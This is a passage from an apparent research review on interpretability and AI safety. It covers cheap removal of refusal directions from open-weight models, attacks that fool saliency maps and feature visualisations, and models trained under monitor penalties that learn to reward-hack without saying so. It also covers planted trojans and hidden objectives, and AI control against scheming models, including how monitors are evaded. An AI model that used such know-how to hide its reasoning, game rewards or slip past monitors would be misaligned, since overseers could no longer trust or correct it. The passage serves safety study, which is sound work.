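Neither study tested removing the refusal direction as an attack, so neither shows how much the 2024 finding added. Arditi and colleagues compared their method with jailbreak prompts by measuring how often each got a model to comply with 159 harmful requests. On two Qwen models, their method beat the best general-purpose prompt by 6 and 9 percentage points. On the two larger Llama 2 models, it did worse than the best prompt by 6 and 11 points. But these Llama 2 models had their standard safety instructions, which someone with the weights can leave out. Without those instructions,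 the method succeeded on 61% to 80% of requests across the three Llama 2 models. The methods also required different resources, so none of these differences is uplift as defined above.

The finding's clearest effect was on the cost of an attack. Arditi and colleagues estimate that their method takes less than $5 of computing for a model with 70 billion parameters, and it needs no examples of harmful answers. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, come closest to a direct comparison with fine-tuning. They report that removing the refusal direction takes less computing than fine-tuning and harms the quality of ordinary answers less. Their main measure, the "safety gap", is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them. It measures what an attacker gains however the safeguards are removed, so it doesn't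 isolate the contribution of interpretability.

None of these studies reports success with and without the interpretability knowledge at the same cost. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposes a similar comparison for open models, judging them by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add to what already exists. But *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that most evaluations still don't make that comparison systematically. Without a measurement, both sides have to assume how many attackers would have paid for fine-tuning if the cheaper method had not existed. Arditi and colleagues in effect assumed that most would have when they wrote that their method "marginally lowers the bar" but does not substantially change the risk of releasing weights.

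Later events give some reason to doubt this. The security company 10a Labs counted models on the sharing platform Hugging Face whose makers had deliberately removed the safeguards (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). People published about 89 a month during the 22 months before November 2025. Then a developer released a tool that automated the removal of refusal directions, and people published about 338 a month over the next four and a half months. The number of people producing such models grew from about 640 to more than 1,055. Evidently, a small reduction in the effort or skill required can matter a great deal to people who were unwilling or unable to do the work before.

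These figures still don't measure uplift. The tool accounted for 54% of new models in early 2026. If that share applies to the whole period, there were about 155 other new models a month, well above the earlier rate, so the growth probably had other causes too. The method is unknown for 21% of the models, and a language model classified them without human checks. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) dates the start of the growth in such models to April 2023, more than a year before the finding.

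More models also don't necessarily mean more misuse. 10a Labs found that the number of applications built on these models began to grow faster in mid-2025, before the tool existed, as the models became easier to install. It judged a quarter of the applications explicitly malicious. An attacker who downloads a model that someone else has modified needs neither interpretability nor fine-tuning. Further knowledge about refusal may therefore be of almost no help with an older model, which others have probably modified already. It is more likely to matter for a new model, before modified copies appear.

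### Attackers who have only an interface

Someone who uses a model through a company's website cannot change its activations or weights, so the 2024 method is of no direct use to them. But Barez and colleagues suggest that an attacker who knows how a model refuses dangerous requests could write requests that don't trigger the mechanism. To learn this about a proprietary model, the attacker would probably have to study an open one and hope that the two work alike. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not apply to proprietary models, which they did not test. They also say it is unclear how well prompts developed on open models work on proprietary ones.

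These attackers also have other options. The competition to attack commercial AI systems produced more than 60,000 exploits, which suggests that finding one did not require a rare insight into how the model works. The company can also respond to a published weakness by changing the model or adding a monitor, but it cannot do either for weights that people have already downloaded.

Interpretability therefore probably gives this group little uplift at present, but this is an inference from their limited access, not a measured result. It would be wrong if mechanisms were so similar across models that studying an open model reliably produced prompts that worked on closed ones. An experiment could check this by giving two teams the same budget and interface, but only one team the interpretability findings. An attacker who stole a company's weights would have all the options of someone with an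 open model.

Knowledge from tampering may be more useful to defenders of closed models. Che and colleagues found that the success of some tampering attacks on a model predicted how vulnerable it was to prompt-only attacks. In their experiments, fine-tuning attacks also succeeded more often than the best prompts, so a developer can use them to make a cautious estimate of how well untried prompts might work.

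### Whether researchers should publish less

In their review of mechanistic interpretability, Barez and colleagues call its techniques "inherently dual-use" and classify malicious use as a current risk. They warn that a method for correcting a model's factual errors can also insert false information, and that an attacker who knows which features a monitor watches may be able to avoid them. They advise researchers to withhold detailed analyses of safety-critical behaviour when the potential harm warrants it, and to work with developers on a fix before disclosing a flaw in a deployed model. Developers should combine several independent safeguards and test them against attackers who know exactly how they work.

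They do not think that dual use justifies restricting interpretability research itself. Openness lets other people check results and find failures that might otherwise stay hidden. Brugere and colleagues had to decide whether to publish when they found that several published defences gave little protection on some models. The result could help an attacker choose a target, but withholding it would have left developers relying on those defences. They published the result and released none of the modified models. Arditi and colleagues argue that decisions about releasing models should rest on a shared understanding of how easily people can remove the safeguards.

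One reason for more restraint in publishing is that flaws in open-weight AI models are harder to fix than flaws in ordinary software. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, because the maker can write a fix within weeks and send it to everyone. They contrast this with a flaw in master-key locks, published by a researcher in 2003, that could be fully fixed only by replacing the locks. Open-weight models are more like the locks. A developer can build a new defence into the next model, but that won't protect existing copies of the 13 models that Arditi and colleagues studied. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant share of cases. However, they were thinking mainly of misuse such as imitating voices, so their conclusion applies to research on refusal only by analogy.

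They also reject the common defence that someone else would soon have published the same thing, because if every researcher reasoned this way, nobody would withhold anything. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

Researchers have options between full publication and secrecy. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) recommends considering whether a release only documents a weakness or materially reduces the effort, expertise or resources needed to exploit it. The 2024 paper documented a weakness and also made it materially easier to exploit. Arditi and colleagues could have reported the finding without releasing their code, which would have given less help to less skilled attackers. But Shevlane and Dafoe expected that publishing a finding without tools would often lead others to make them. The tool that 10a Labs describes appeared 17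 months after the paper and came from someone else, so withholding the code might have delayed such a tool without preventing it.

The strongest argument for publishing the finding is that attackers could already remove safeguards by fine-tuning, but this also limits what publication can achieve. If developers already knew that anyone with the weights could do this, the finding was less of a warning than it might seem. And as long as fine-tuning still works, a defence that protects only the refusal direction mainly makes an attack take more effort. The finding may have more lasting value to defenders in closed models, where developers can use what they learn about refusal but attackers cannot reach the internals.

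## How interpretability tools hold up under adversarial pressure

Interpretability tools can fail under three kinds of adversarial pressure. An outsider can choose inputs that make a tool give a false reading of the model. A developer can build a model so that an auditor's tools give misleading results. Training can reward a model for producing whatever readings its developer hopes to see. Training pressure is the most worrying of these for AI safety, because it can make a tool unreliable without anyone intending to deceive.

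### Inputs that change the explanation but not the answer

An attacker can change the explanation of a classifier's answer without changing the answer, as Ghorbani, Abid and Zou found in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017). They computed saliency maps for 512 ImageNet photographs that a small network classified correctly. They used three methods: the plain gradient; integrated gradients, which adds up the gradient over a series of images between a neutral reference and the photograph; and DeepLIFT, which compares the network's activations on the photograph with those on a reference.

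For each photograph, the attacks searched for tiny pixel changes that would alter the map as much as possible without changing the predicted class. Some attacks reduced the importance of the pixels that had mattered most. Others moved the centre of the map or concentrated it in a region the attacker had picked. All three methods of producing the maps were vulnerable. In the examples shown, no pixel changed by more than 8 brightness steps, yet the maps shifted to parts of the picture that a person would consider irrelevant.

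For example, if a classifier correctly labels a medical scan as malignant but the map highlights the wrong area, a doctor might take the biopsy from the wrong place. Checking the label would not reveal the attack.

Ghorbani and colleagues trace the problem to the many linear pieces that make up a network. For example, suppose a network takes two pixels as input and its score is the larger of 3x₁ + x₂ and x₁ + 3x₂. For the image (1.01, 1), the first expression is larger. The score is 4.03 and the gradient is (3, 1), so the map marks the first pixel as three times as important as the second. For (0.99, 1), the second expression is larger. The gradient is now (1, 3), which reverses the map, although the score has fallen by only 1%, to 3.99.

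Both maps show the gradient correctly. The mistake is to treat the gradient at one point as the reason for the classification. Drawing the same gradient better would not fix that, but a smoother network might. *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) describes a form of adversarial training that protects the saliency map instead of the label. On handwritten digits, this training made the maps considerably harder to manipulate, had little effect on accuracy, and improved the maps even for unattacked images. A method from robustness research therefore improved an interpretability tool, although only on a very simple dataset.

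With newer mechanistic methods, researchers test an explanation by changing the network's internals, a check that saliency maps lack. This makes them less likely to believe a wrong explanation, but it doesn't stop an outsider from looking for inputs that a tool misreads. The probes that Google DeepMind built for Gemini, for example, did little against attacks that adapted to them.

### Models built to mislead an auditor

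Feature visualisation searches for an image that maximises one activation. It relies on artificial images, and whoever controls the weights can make the network treat these differently from photographs. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann et al., 2023) describes a hypothetical start-up that wants to hide part of its model's behaviour from a regulator who audits it with this method.

Geirhos and colleagues showed two ways to make feature visualisations misleading. These are artificial images generated to show what a unit in a network detects. One way was to add a small circuit with a classifier that told photographs from artificial images 99.49% of the time, so that the unit could respond differently to each. Volkswagen's diesel cars cheated in much the same way, with software that recognised an emissions test and ran the engine differently during it. A unit that detected feathers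 still detected them in photographs, but its visualisation could show a doughnut or the Mona Lisa. When the researchers manipulated every unit in the last layer, the network's ImageNet accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

Geirhos and colleagues' other method needed no classifier. They added units that did not activate on photographs but dominated the visualisations, which was possible because visualisations produce much larger activations than photographs do. In a second network, this made the visualisations of all 512 units in one layer nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy.

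Geirhos and colleagues think this kind of fraud may rarely be plausible, and were more interested in whether ordinary networks have a similar problem. If the visualisation of a "cat" unit shows the features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate many of the same units as a photograph of a cat. They used the similarity between two photographs of the same class as the best possible result, and compared it with the similarity between photographs of different classes. Although nobody had tampered with the network, it processed visualisations largely along different paths from photographs.

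Geirhos and colleagues also proved that a feature visualisation is guaranteed to be reliable only if the person using it already knows a lot about the network. They still consider the method useful, and suggest building networks with a structure that makes it more reliable. Adversarially trained networks are one candidate, since Engstrom and colleagues got recognisable features from them without special constraints. But even a recognisable visualisation may take a different path through the network than a photograph does, and checking this would require running Geirhos and colleagues' test on adversarially trained networks.

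Probes and sparse autoencoders avoid this trick if researchers use them on activations from real text or photographs. They have other weaknesses even when nobody is attempting deception. Barez and colleagues list unstable features across seeds as one failure mode of sparse autoencoders, meaning that two autoencoders trained from different random starting points can find different features. They also list false confidence based on partial or incorrect understanding as a risk of mechanistic interpretability. A developer who wanted to deceive an auditor could try to exploit that confidence.

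### What happens when a developer trains on the signal

If a developer penalises a model in training whenever a tool detects misbehaviour, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving well or by misbehaving in a way that the tool misses. The penalty does not distinguish between the two. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger thezvi therefore argues that developers should train only on a model's final output, and never on how the model arrived at it or on what an interpretability technique reveals about that process, because doing so would train the model to defeat the technique.

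*Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses the incentives of an AI agent that gains reward for completing a task and loses reward when an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a rule. For example, suppose honest work earns an average reward of 4, while a rule-breaking shortcut earns 10 but loses 20 if caught. If the monitor catches half of the shortcuts the agent discusses openly, an open shortcut earns an average of 10 − 0.5 × 20 = 0, less than honest work. But if the monitor catches only a tenth of the shortcuts the agent takes silently, a silent shortcut earns an average of 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, twice as much as honest work.

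A penalty of 70 would reduce the reward for the silent shortcut to 3, so honest work would again earn the most. But the shortcut would earn more once the model learned to get caught less than about 9% of the time. Baum argues that more training can make a model less safe for this reason, and that better monitors help but lead to a contest that developers may need to win every time.

The argument shows that an incentive exists, but not that models will act on it. Training can only reinforce behaviour that the model tries, so a model that rarely tries silent shortcuts may learn honesty first. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 paper on the reasoning that models write before they answer, found some support for both outcomes. The researchers had GPT-4o read the reasoning of a stronger model, o3-mini, during coding tasks to catch reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the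 task as intended. Reading the reasoning could be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs.

Making the monitor part of the training reward and optimising only lightly produced agents that were both more capable and better aligned, but the benefit did not last under stronger optimisation. The forum post *OpenAI's myopia just keeps causing alignment problems* summarises the finding by saying that a model rewarded for hacking but penalised for openly reasoning about it learns to hack in ways the monitor misses. The post also suggests that similar pressure may have caused the garbled reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model, but OpenAI never explained the cause.

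### An accidental experiment at Google

Google found the same effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), published with the model's release in October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts had also applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the details, and *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main passage. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released. Google analysed it to estimate how training affects written reasoning.

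During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone tracking only the wording would have concluded that the penalty was working very well.

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 solutions are hacks at the start, and the model doesn't mention 112 of them in its reasoning. About 1.2% of the solutions with clean reasoning are then hacks. If the number of hacks rises by 26%, in line with the signs of hacking in the solutions, there are 1,260 at the end, and the model doesn't mention 459 of them. Hacks now make up 5% of the solutions with clean reasoning. A monitor can still catch most hacks, since the model openly discusses about 800 of them, but clean reasoning has become much weaker evidence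 of honest work.

The same figures imply that the number of openly discussed hacks fell by about 10%, much less than the 61% drop in wording. The model may have discussed each hack more briefly or in less obvious terms. Further training might then have made many of the remaining 800 hacks hard to detect, although the run does not show this.

Longer training alone might have changed how the model writes. Google therefore looked at a comparable run in which it had hidden the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant there, so the penalty probably caused the change. Two small runs can't show how large the effect would be in a frontier model, but they agree with OpenAI's result, and nobody had designed the training to produce the effect.

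### From written reasoning to activations

Reading a model's written reasoning counts as interpretability only in a broad sense, because it requires no access to the model's internals and the model may compute things that it never writes down. The reasoning is still more informative than an ordinary answer because the model uses it as working memory. A model that needs many steps to plan a shortcut may have to write some of them down.

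How much of its reasoning a model has to write down can change. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling the content of its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the relevant benchmark did not exist. A model with that ability could more easily leave out incriminating steps. According to a TechCrunch report that Slashdot reposted in *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model does some of its thinking outside the usual sequence of written steps. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) describes a large investment in monitoring written reasoning, as well as preparations for losing it. If that happens, the company expects to rely next on AI control.

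Activations seem harder to falsify, since a model that carries out a shortcut has to represent the relevant information somewhere. But a simple probe reads only one direction. The two-unit probe described earlier, with w = (4, −2) and b = −1, gives activations of (0.9, 0.2) a probability of 0.90. If training moves them to (0.4, 0.9), the probability falls to 0.23 and the probe raises no alarm. The later layers can adapt to the new position and produce the same behaviour. A real layer has thousands of dimensions, so information can move to many directions that the probe doesn't read.

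Brugere and colleagues trained models so that harmful and harmless requests overlapped along the refusal direction, while the models still refused the harmful ones. Their aim was to protect the models, but training that penalised a probe's alarms could have the same effect.

In *RL-Obfuscation* (2025), Gupta and Jenner used reinforcement learning to train language models to evade monitors that read their activations. Monitors that judged each token separately were highly vulnerable, but those that took the whole text into account, for example by using the highest score of any token, were robust. Models can therefore learn to evade at least some probes, as they can with monitors of their written reasoning, but how quickly a probe fails depends on its design.

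Developers can also train a new probe on the finished model, which may find the information again if it has only moved within the activations. They have no equivalent remedy for text. Training the new probe requires labelled examples of the misbehaviour, which are hard to get if the model has learned to hide it from every other check as well.

### Keeping some signals for checking only

One response is to train on some signals and hold others back for testing. Suppose that 20 of every 100 training runs produce a deceptive model, and that a held-out check passes every honest model but only a tenth of the deceptive ones. Of the 82 models that pass, 2 are deceptive, or about 2.4%. If the developer instead trained against the check until it missed every deceptive model, without making any of them honest, all 100 would pass and 20% would be deceptive.

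Training on a signal and monitoring with it can be substitutes under the test for complements. If monitoring alone is worth 10, training alone is worth 6 and doing both is worth 8, a developer who already monitors loses 2 by also training on the signal, while one who would never monitor gains 6. This may be why both thezvi's absolute rule and OpenAI's result under light optimisation have some appeal. Light training helps as long as it changes the behaviour more than it damages the signal, but a developer can't tell when that stops being true without a second signal that wasn't used in training. Google could measure the damage only because it also examined the solutions themselves.

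Keeping a signal out of training is hard. Google's penalty reached the written reasoning by mistake. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) lists the exposure of written reasoning to grading pressure among the topics of Anthropic's August 2026 report, with the comment "quite a lot". Developers can also apply pressure indirectly, by adjusting the training method until a model passes a check. This selects for models that pass, although the pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every training step.

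Baum raises a deeper objection, that training can favour motivated reasoning even if the reward never evaluates the reasoning. If breaking a rule would earn more reward, training may favour reasoning that justifies breaking it, because that reasoning leads to actions that score well. A monitor that reads the reasoning might then see what looks like a sincere argument that the rule doesn't apply. Leaving the reasoning out of the reward removes the direct incentive to hide a violation, but the model can still earn reward by breaking the rule.

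### Finding flaws that researchers have planted

Adversarial methods can also show which interpretability tools are reliable. Nobody knows the correct explanation of an ordinary network's behaviour, so a convincing but wrong one is hard to recognise. To solve this, researchers can plant a known flaw, such as a trojan (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger). They then test whether people who don't know what the flaw is can find it with an interpretability tool.

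*Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper et al., 2023) tests interpretability tools on an image classifier with 12 planted trojans of three types. Sixteen saliency and attribution methods often failed to identify the trojans, even when the researchers supplied images that contained the trigger. No attacker was trying to mislead these methods, so vulnerability to attack is not their only weakness. Other methods construct an image of the trigger from the network itself and don't need such examples. The benchmark tested several of them with human subjects.

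People did better with several tools at once than with any single one, which Casper takes as a reason to collect many tools instead of looking for one best method. Because human subjects were expensive, the researchers tried to replace them with CLIP, a model that matches images with text, but it did poorly by comparison.

Attacks can serve as interpretability tools, but an attack that looks like static is hard to describe. Casper and others therefore argue for attacks made of features people can describe. If adding a recognisable object to photographs reliably fools a classifier, the attack also helps explain the classifier's mistakes, and anyone can check that explanation on new photographs.

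Later tests used language models instead of image classifiers. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue the hidden goal of exploiting errors in the reward models that developers use to grade answers. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it, and three found the hidden goal, using sparse autoencoders, attacks on the model's behaviour and analysis of the training data. The team that failed had neither the weights nor the training data. The exercise shows that access matters, but the successful teams had the training data as well as the weights, so it doesn't show how much interpretability contributed.

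In *AuditBench* (2026), an AI agent used different sets of tools to investigate 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't admit to when asked. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the agent did best with black-box tools, especially ones in which other models generated varied prompts. Some tools that worked well by themselves did not help the agent. Models with more adversarial training against confessing were harder to audit. This suggests that robustness work can hinder interpretability, because training that makes a model keep its behaviour under attack can also protect a behaviour that its developers want to find.

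Planted flaws are an imperfect substitute for real ones because researchers choose flaws they can describe, while a problem that arises in ordinary training may be more diffuse or have no clear trigger. Casper would therefore prefer that researchers use the tools to find and verify unknown problems in deployed systems, where they can't pick convenient examples and a tool has to compete with every other method.

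Casper also suggests latent adversarial training as an alternative to mechanistic interpretability for models that are only pretending to be aligned, because it might remove a hidden behaviour without anyone having to locate it. If it worked reliably, these interpretability tools would be less valuable. Testing it would require models with known hidden behaviours, and Casper suggests a simple version. A language model learns many ordinary phrases that never appear in its training data, so researchers could try to train it never to produce some of them, even while they disturb its activations.

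## AI control without interpretability, and how much robustness it needs

AI control is meant to work even if nobody can determine a model's goals. Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt set out the reasoning in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* (2024). They are mainly concerned with schemers, models that hide their aims and try to subvert their developers' safeguards. If a developer invests in both alignment and control, a schemer can cause a catastrophe only if both fail.

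### Why control researchers set interpretability aside

Shlegeris and Greenblatt want tests of control to treat the model as a near-black box. They would give no credit to a safeguard that uses the model's internals in any way other than ordinary training.

Control research avoids relying on interpretability partly because interpretability might not be ready in time. Developers may soon have to manage the risk of scheming, and Shlegeris and Greenblatt knew of no research that seemed overwhelmingly likely to make control unnecessary, even given ten years. They therefore preferred methods that required no scientific breakthrough.

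Shlegeris and Greenblatt also worried that tools for reading a model's internals would give wrong answers about schemers in particular. A probe trained on invented examples of dangerous actions might not recognise a schemer's own dangerous actions, depending on how the schemer represents them, and they could not think of an experiment that would show whether it does. A schemer might also sabotage experiments, for example by acting as if training it to be honest in one setting had made it honest in others.

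Their third reason is that a model's capabilities are easier to test than its goals. A model that behaves well in a test may have good goals, or it may be a schemer that has recognised the test. But if a capable red team spends months looking for a way to cause harm with the model and fails, that is evidence that the model could not either. The red team has more time than the model, knows more about the safeguards and can learn from its failures.

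From this, Shlegeris and Greenblatt derived a strict rule of rejecting any safeguard that a model built by the red team could evade. The rule excludes nearly every method that depends on a network's internals, because a red team can make those internals misleading, as Geirhos and colleagues did to defeat feature visualisation. Such methods could still be useful, because they distinguished the control they can measure from the safety a developer has in practice, and a probe could improve safety without improving the measurement. They doubted that the difference would be large without substantial scientific advances. They also thought methods based on internals were more promising against dangers other than scheming, because the model would then have no reason to sabotage the tests.

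### How well the reasons hold up

The argument from readiness is weaker than it was in 2024. Google has deployed probes in Gemini, and Anthropic and Reflection have tested theirs on large amounts of data. But these probes are meant to detect requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons. Developers have plenty of examples of such requests and far fewer of real scheming, so success against misuse is only weak evidence that a probe would detect a scheming model.

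Models can learn to evade some monitors of their activations, which supports the worry about wrong readings. But control tests also depend on an assumption about models' internals. Shlegeris and Greenblatt argue that current language models can do only a little step-by-step reasoning without writing it down. If a developer monitors the written reasoning, a scheming model has to devise its plan in very little time, and a red team with months to work should be able to match it. The same limit would make it hard for a model to deliberately underperform when testers measure its abilities.

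This assumption may not hold for much longer. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say long chains of unreadable reasoning are one of the main reasons the first very useful AI systems could be uncontrollable, and OpenAI's Astra reportedly already does some of its thinking outside the usual written steps. Researchers can estimate the danger from outside the model by measuring how hard a problem it can solve without writing out its reasoning. This shows how much hidden reasoning the model is capable of, but they would probably have to look inside the model to learn what it uses that reasoning for.

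Developers can test control directly, but the tests are imprecise. Shlegeris and Greenblatt say that if a test put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance would probably be 5% to 20%, because the test might have failed. Developers also have to decide which models to treat as possible schemers and which to trust as monitors. Shlegeris and Greenblatt trusted GPT-4 because it did not seem capable enough to scheme, and they would have been much more pessimistic about control if every model smarter than GPT-3 had been colluding against its developers. In *On requiring very good capability evaluations*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, a proponent of control concedes that deciding which models could be scheming is among the least precise parts of the proposal.

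In a more recent statement, Redwood Research predicts that as models get better at recognising tests, it will become harder to verify that they are trustworthy, and therefore more important to limit the damage an untrustworthy model could do. That is reasonable, but the same trend makes control harder, because many control methods depend on a trusted model. A way to verify that a model is trustworthy by examining its internals would therefore make control more effective.

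### Whether control makes interpretability less urgent

Shlegeris and Greenblatt don't expect black-box control to work on AI that is far more capable than people. They hope it will let developers use less capable systems safely, partly for safety research. In their example, developers would need 30 years of ordinary research before AI could replace all earlier human work. With AI that speeds up research 30 times, that research would take one year, plus three months to set up the safeguards.

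If some of that research is on interpretability, control lets developers postpone it, so the two fields are substitutes in the short run. But the delay may be brief. Shlegeris and Greenblatt think it reasonably likely that, if companies advance as fast as possible, the first uncontrollable AI will arrive only six months to a year after the first very useful controllable one. An interpretability method that is still immature at the start of that period would have to improve very quickly, and the models it is supposed to check would do much of the work.

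Neel Nanda, who runs Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, and Joshua Clymer of Redwood Research discussed what interpretability could offer control in *White-box Methods for AI Control* (2025). Nanda, who called their own knowledge of control shallow, defined white-box control as anything that helps with control and uses a model's activations or parameters. On this view, a safeguard should be judged by whether it stops a dangerous model, regardless of whether it came from interpretability research.

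Nanda warned control researchers not to choose white-box methods just because they feel safer. A more robust method should outperform the alternatives in a test, for example on data unlike its training data. Nanda no longer believed that the right sparse autoencoder would perfectly decipher a model's concepts, and said that simple prompting had solved the last two problems Nanda's team tried. Asked for a five-second answer on whether the simplest possible probe would be good enough, Nanda said "60% yes".

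Nanda and Clymer also discussed whether reading a model's written reasoning might be enough. Nanda favoured this but expected it to stop working eventually, because a model can easily infer that people might read its plans. Clymer compared a model that depends on written reasoning to a person who can think for only ten seconds at a time and has to write everything else down. Nanda was not sure the comparison was fair, since language models may be much better than people at hiding messages in text.

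Nanda also described a practical link between the fields. To use control methods, a company has to build monitoring into the systems that run its models, and Nanda thought engineers and executives would probably want a reason to do this other than the prospect of scheming. A monitor that solves an everyday problem gives them one, and the company could later adapt it for control. The probes that companies now use or test against misuse could be such monitors, even if they can't yet recognise a scheming model.

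### What a second monitor adds

Suppose a developer has a monitor that reads a model's actions and misses 20% of dangerous ones. The developer adds a probe on the model's activations, which also misses 20%, and investigates whenever either raises an alarm. If the misses are independent, the two together miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If the misses have a correlation of ρ, the share that both miss is

m² + ρm(1 − m),

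where *m* is the miss rate of each. With m = 0.2 and ρ = 0.5, this is 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12%. At a correlation of 1, the second monitor adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%.

Let V be the share of dangerous actions caught. The probe alone adds 80 percentage points to V. When the first monitor is already in use, the probe adds 16 points if the two monitors' misses are independent and 8 if the misses have a correlation of 0.5. Both gains are smaller than 80 points, so the monitors are substitutes under the test for complements. Two monitors used this way can never be complements on catch rate, because together they cannot catch more than the sum of what each catches alone.

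If V is instead the logarithm of the factor by which monitoring reduces misses, independent monitors are neither complements nor substitutes, because each divides the misses by five whether or not the other is present. If the monitors' misses have a correlation of 0.5, adding the second monitor only reduces misses from 20% to 12%, a factor of about 1.7. Interpretability is therefore most useful to control as a source of monitors that make different mistakes from other monitors. Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe whose scores agreed relatively little with a language model's, which is some evidence that interpretability can provide such monitors.

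That evidence came from people trying to get information about weapons, whereas a schemer might deliberately choose actions that both monitors miss. Suppose it has 25 ways to do the same damage, and 4% of such actions get past both of two independent monitors, which is one of the 25 on average. A model that picks at random succeeds 4% of the time, but one that knows the monitors' weaknesses can pick the action that works. The correlation between the monitors' misses on ordinary attacks may therefore understate how often a schemer would get past both. A second monitor also adds false alarms, so a fair comparison would let the single monitor raise as many alarms as the pair.

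### What a diagnosis adds

A second monitor can only flag behavior that looks wrong. Interpretability might also show why the model acted as it did, which affects what the developer should do next. A model that deletes a log file may have misunderstood its instructions, followed malicious text on a web page or tried to hide what it had done. The developer might clarify the instructions in the first case and block the text in the second, but should probably stop using the model in the third.

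This matters most when each incident is ambiguous. Redwood Research's *Reading List* (2025) describes a class of threats, including research sabotage, in which a catastrophe requires many failures and each failure is only weak evidence of malign intent. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that a model is sabotaging its work, then finds an error that a saboteur would be twice as likely to make as an honest model. The chance rises to only about 2%. Ten such errors would raise it to about 91% if they were independent, but they may not be, because an honest model with one persistent weakness might make the same error ten times.

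Now suppose an interpretability tool indicates that the model represented the correct answer and then wrote the wrong one, and that this result is 20 times as likely if the model is a saboteur as if it is not. This single finding would raise the chance that the model is a saboteur from 1% to about 17%, enough to justify a serious investigation. No one has shown that a tool can provide evidence this strong about a real schemer.

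A detector and a diagnostic tool are more likely to complement each other than two detectors are. Suppose an alarm is worth 10 on its own because the developer can block the action, and a diagnostic tool is worth 0 without an incident to examine. If the two together are worth 18, the tool adds 8, but only when there is an alarm.

Nanda was very optimistic that interpretability would help debug models, and praised Anthropic's exercise in which teams looked for a model's hidden goal. But Nanda thought the comparison favoured the teams with interpretability tools, because researchers had spent a year getting good at sparse autoencoders but not a year on black-box debugging. Researchers had also since worked out how to do those teams' work without autoencoders.

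A diagnosis may not convince outsiders either. Greenblatt titled an April 2025 essay *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*. If he is right, a finding about activations would mainly help researchers decide where to look for a behavioural demonstration.

### The objection that AI monitors are easy to fool

People can't check every action of a fast and widely used model, so control often depends on AI monitors. Critics object that these monitors are not adversarially robust. Adam Gleave and Euan McLean of the AI safety research organisation FAR.AI made a general version of this argument in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023).

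They pointed out that most plans for aligning a powerful AI system use helper systems to train or check it, and that such a plan fails if the main system can exploit the helper. They judged this risk by the main system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper. They considered the risk high for a helper that grades the main system during training, because training rewards any output that gets a good grade, even if the helper graded it wrongly. They judged the risk to be low to medium for a tool that only inspects the main system, because the main system gets no reward for fooling the tool, usually can't practise on it, and has at most indirect influence over its own weights.

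If a developer keeps a control monitor out of training, the model gets no direct reward for fooling it. But the model writes much of what the monitor reads, so it has more influence over the monitor than over a tool that examines the model's weights. By Gleave and McLean's reasoning, interpretability could therefore give control a monitor that the model can influence less, although training can change activations too.

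Their evidence that helpers will be vulnerable included KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any person but can still be exploited. Gleave and others trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. The researchers had expected Go programs to be unusually hard to exploit, because resisting an opponent is the aim of the game.

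Gleave and McLean gave a 20% probability that researchers would solve robustness before AI transformed the world, 45% that they would solve it afterwards and 35% that they never would. They counted robustness as solved as long as nobody could exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe. They preferred to look for methods that work even when helper systems are vulnerable, because robustness research had made modest progress despite a great deal of effort.

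The best-known reply from control researchers is the essay *Why imperfect adversarial robustness doesn't doom AI control*, which Redwood Research attributes to Shlegeris and dates to November 2024. Shlegeris agreed that more robust monitors would help, but argued that robustness researchers usually study a problem that is much easier for the attacker, because they count a defence as broken if any attack works, even after many failures. A scheming model might get very few tries before its developer notices. This is compatible with much of what Gleave and McLean wrote, since a control scheme that tolerates a fallible monitor is one way to work with vulnerable helpers.

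### How many tries the model gets

Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of being fooled on each try. An outsider who can try 100 times without consequences has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63% chance of at least one success. Now suppose a model has the same 1% chance, but the developer catches it on 50% of its tries and then stops using it. On the other 49%, nothing happens and the model can try again. Its chance of ever succeeding is

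0.01 + 0.49 × 0.01 + 0.49² × 0.01 + … = 0.01 / (1 − 0.49) = 0.01 / 0.51,

or about 2%. In general, if each try succeeds with probability *s* and leads to capture with probability *c*, the model succeeds before capture with probability

s / (s + c).

The monitor is equally easy to fool in both cases, and only the consequences of failure are different. When *s* is small, the risk is close to s/c, so doubling the chance of capture helps about as much as halving the chance of fooling the monitor:

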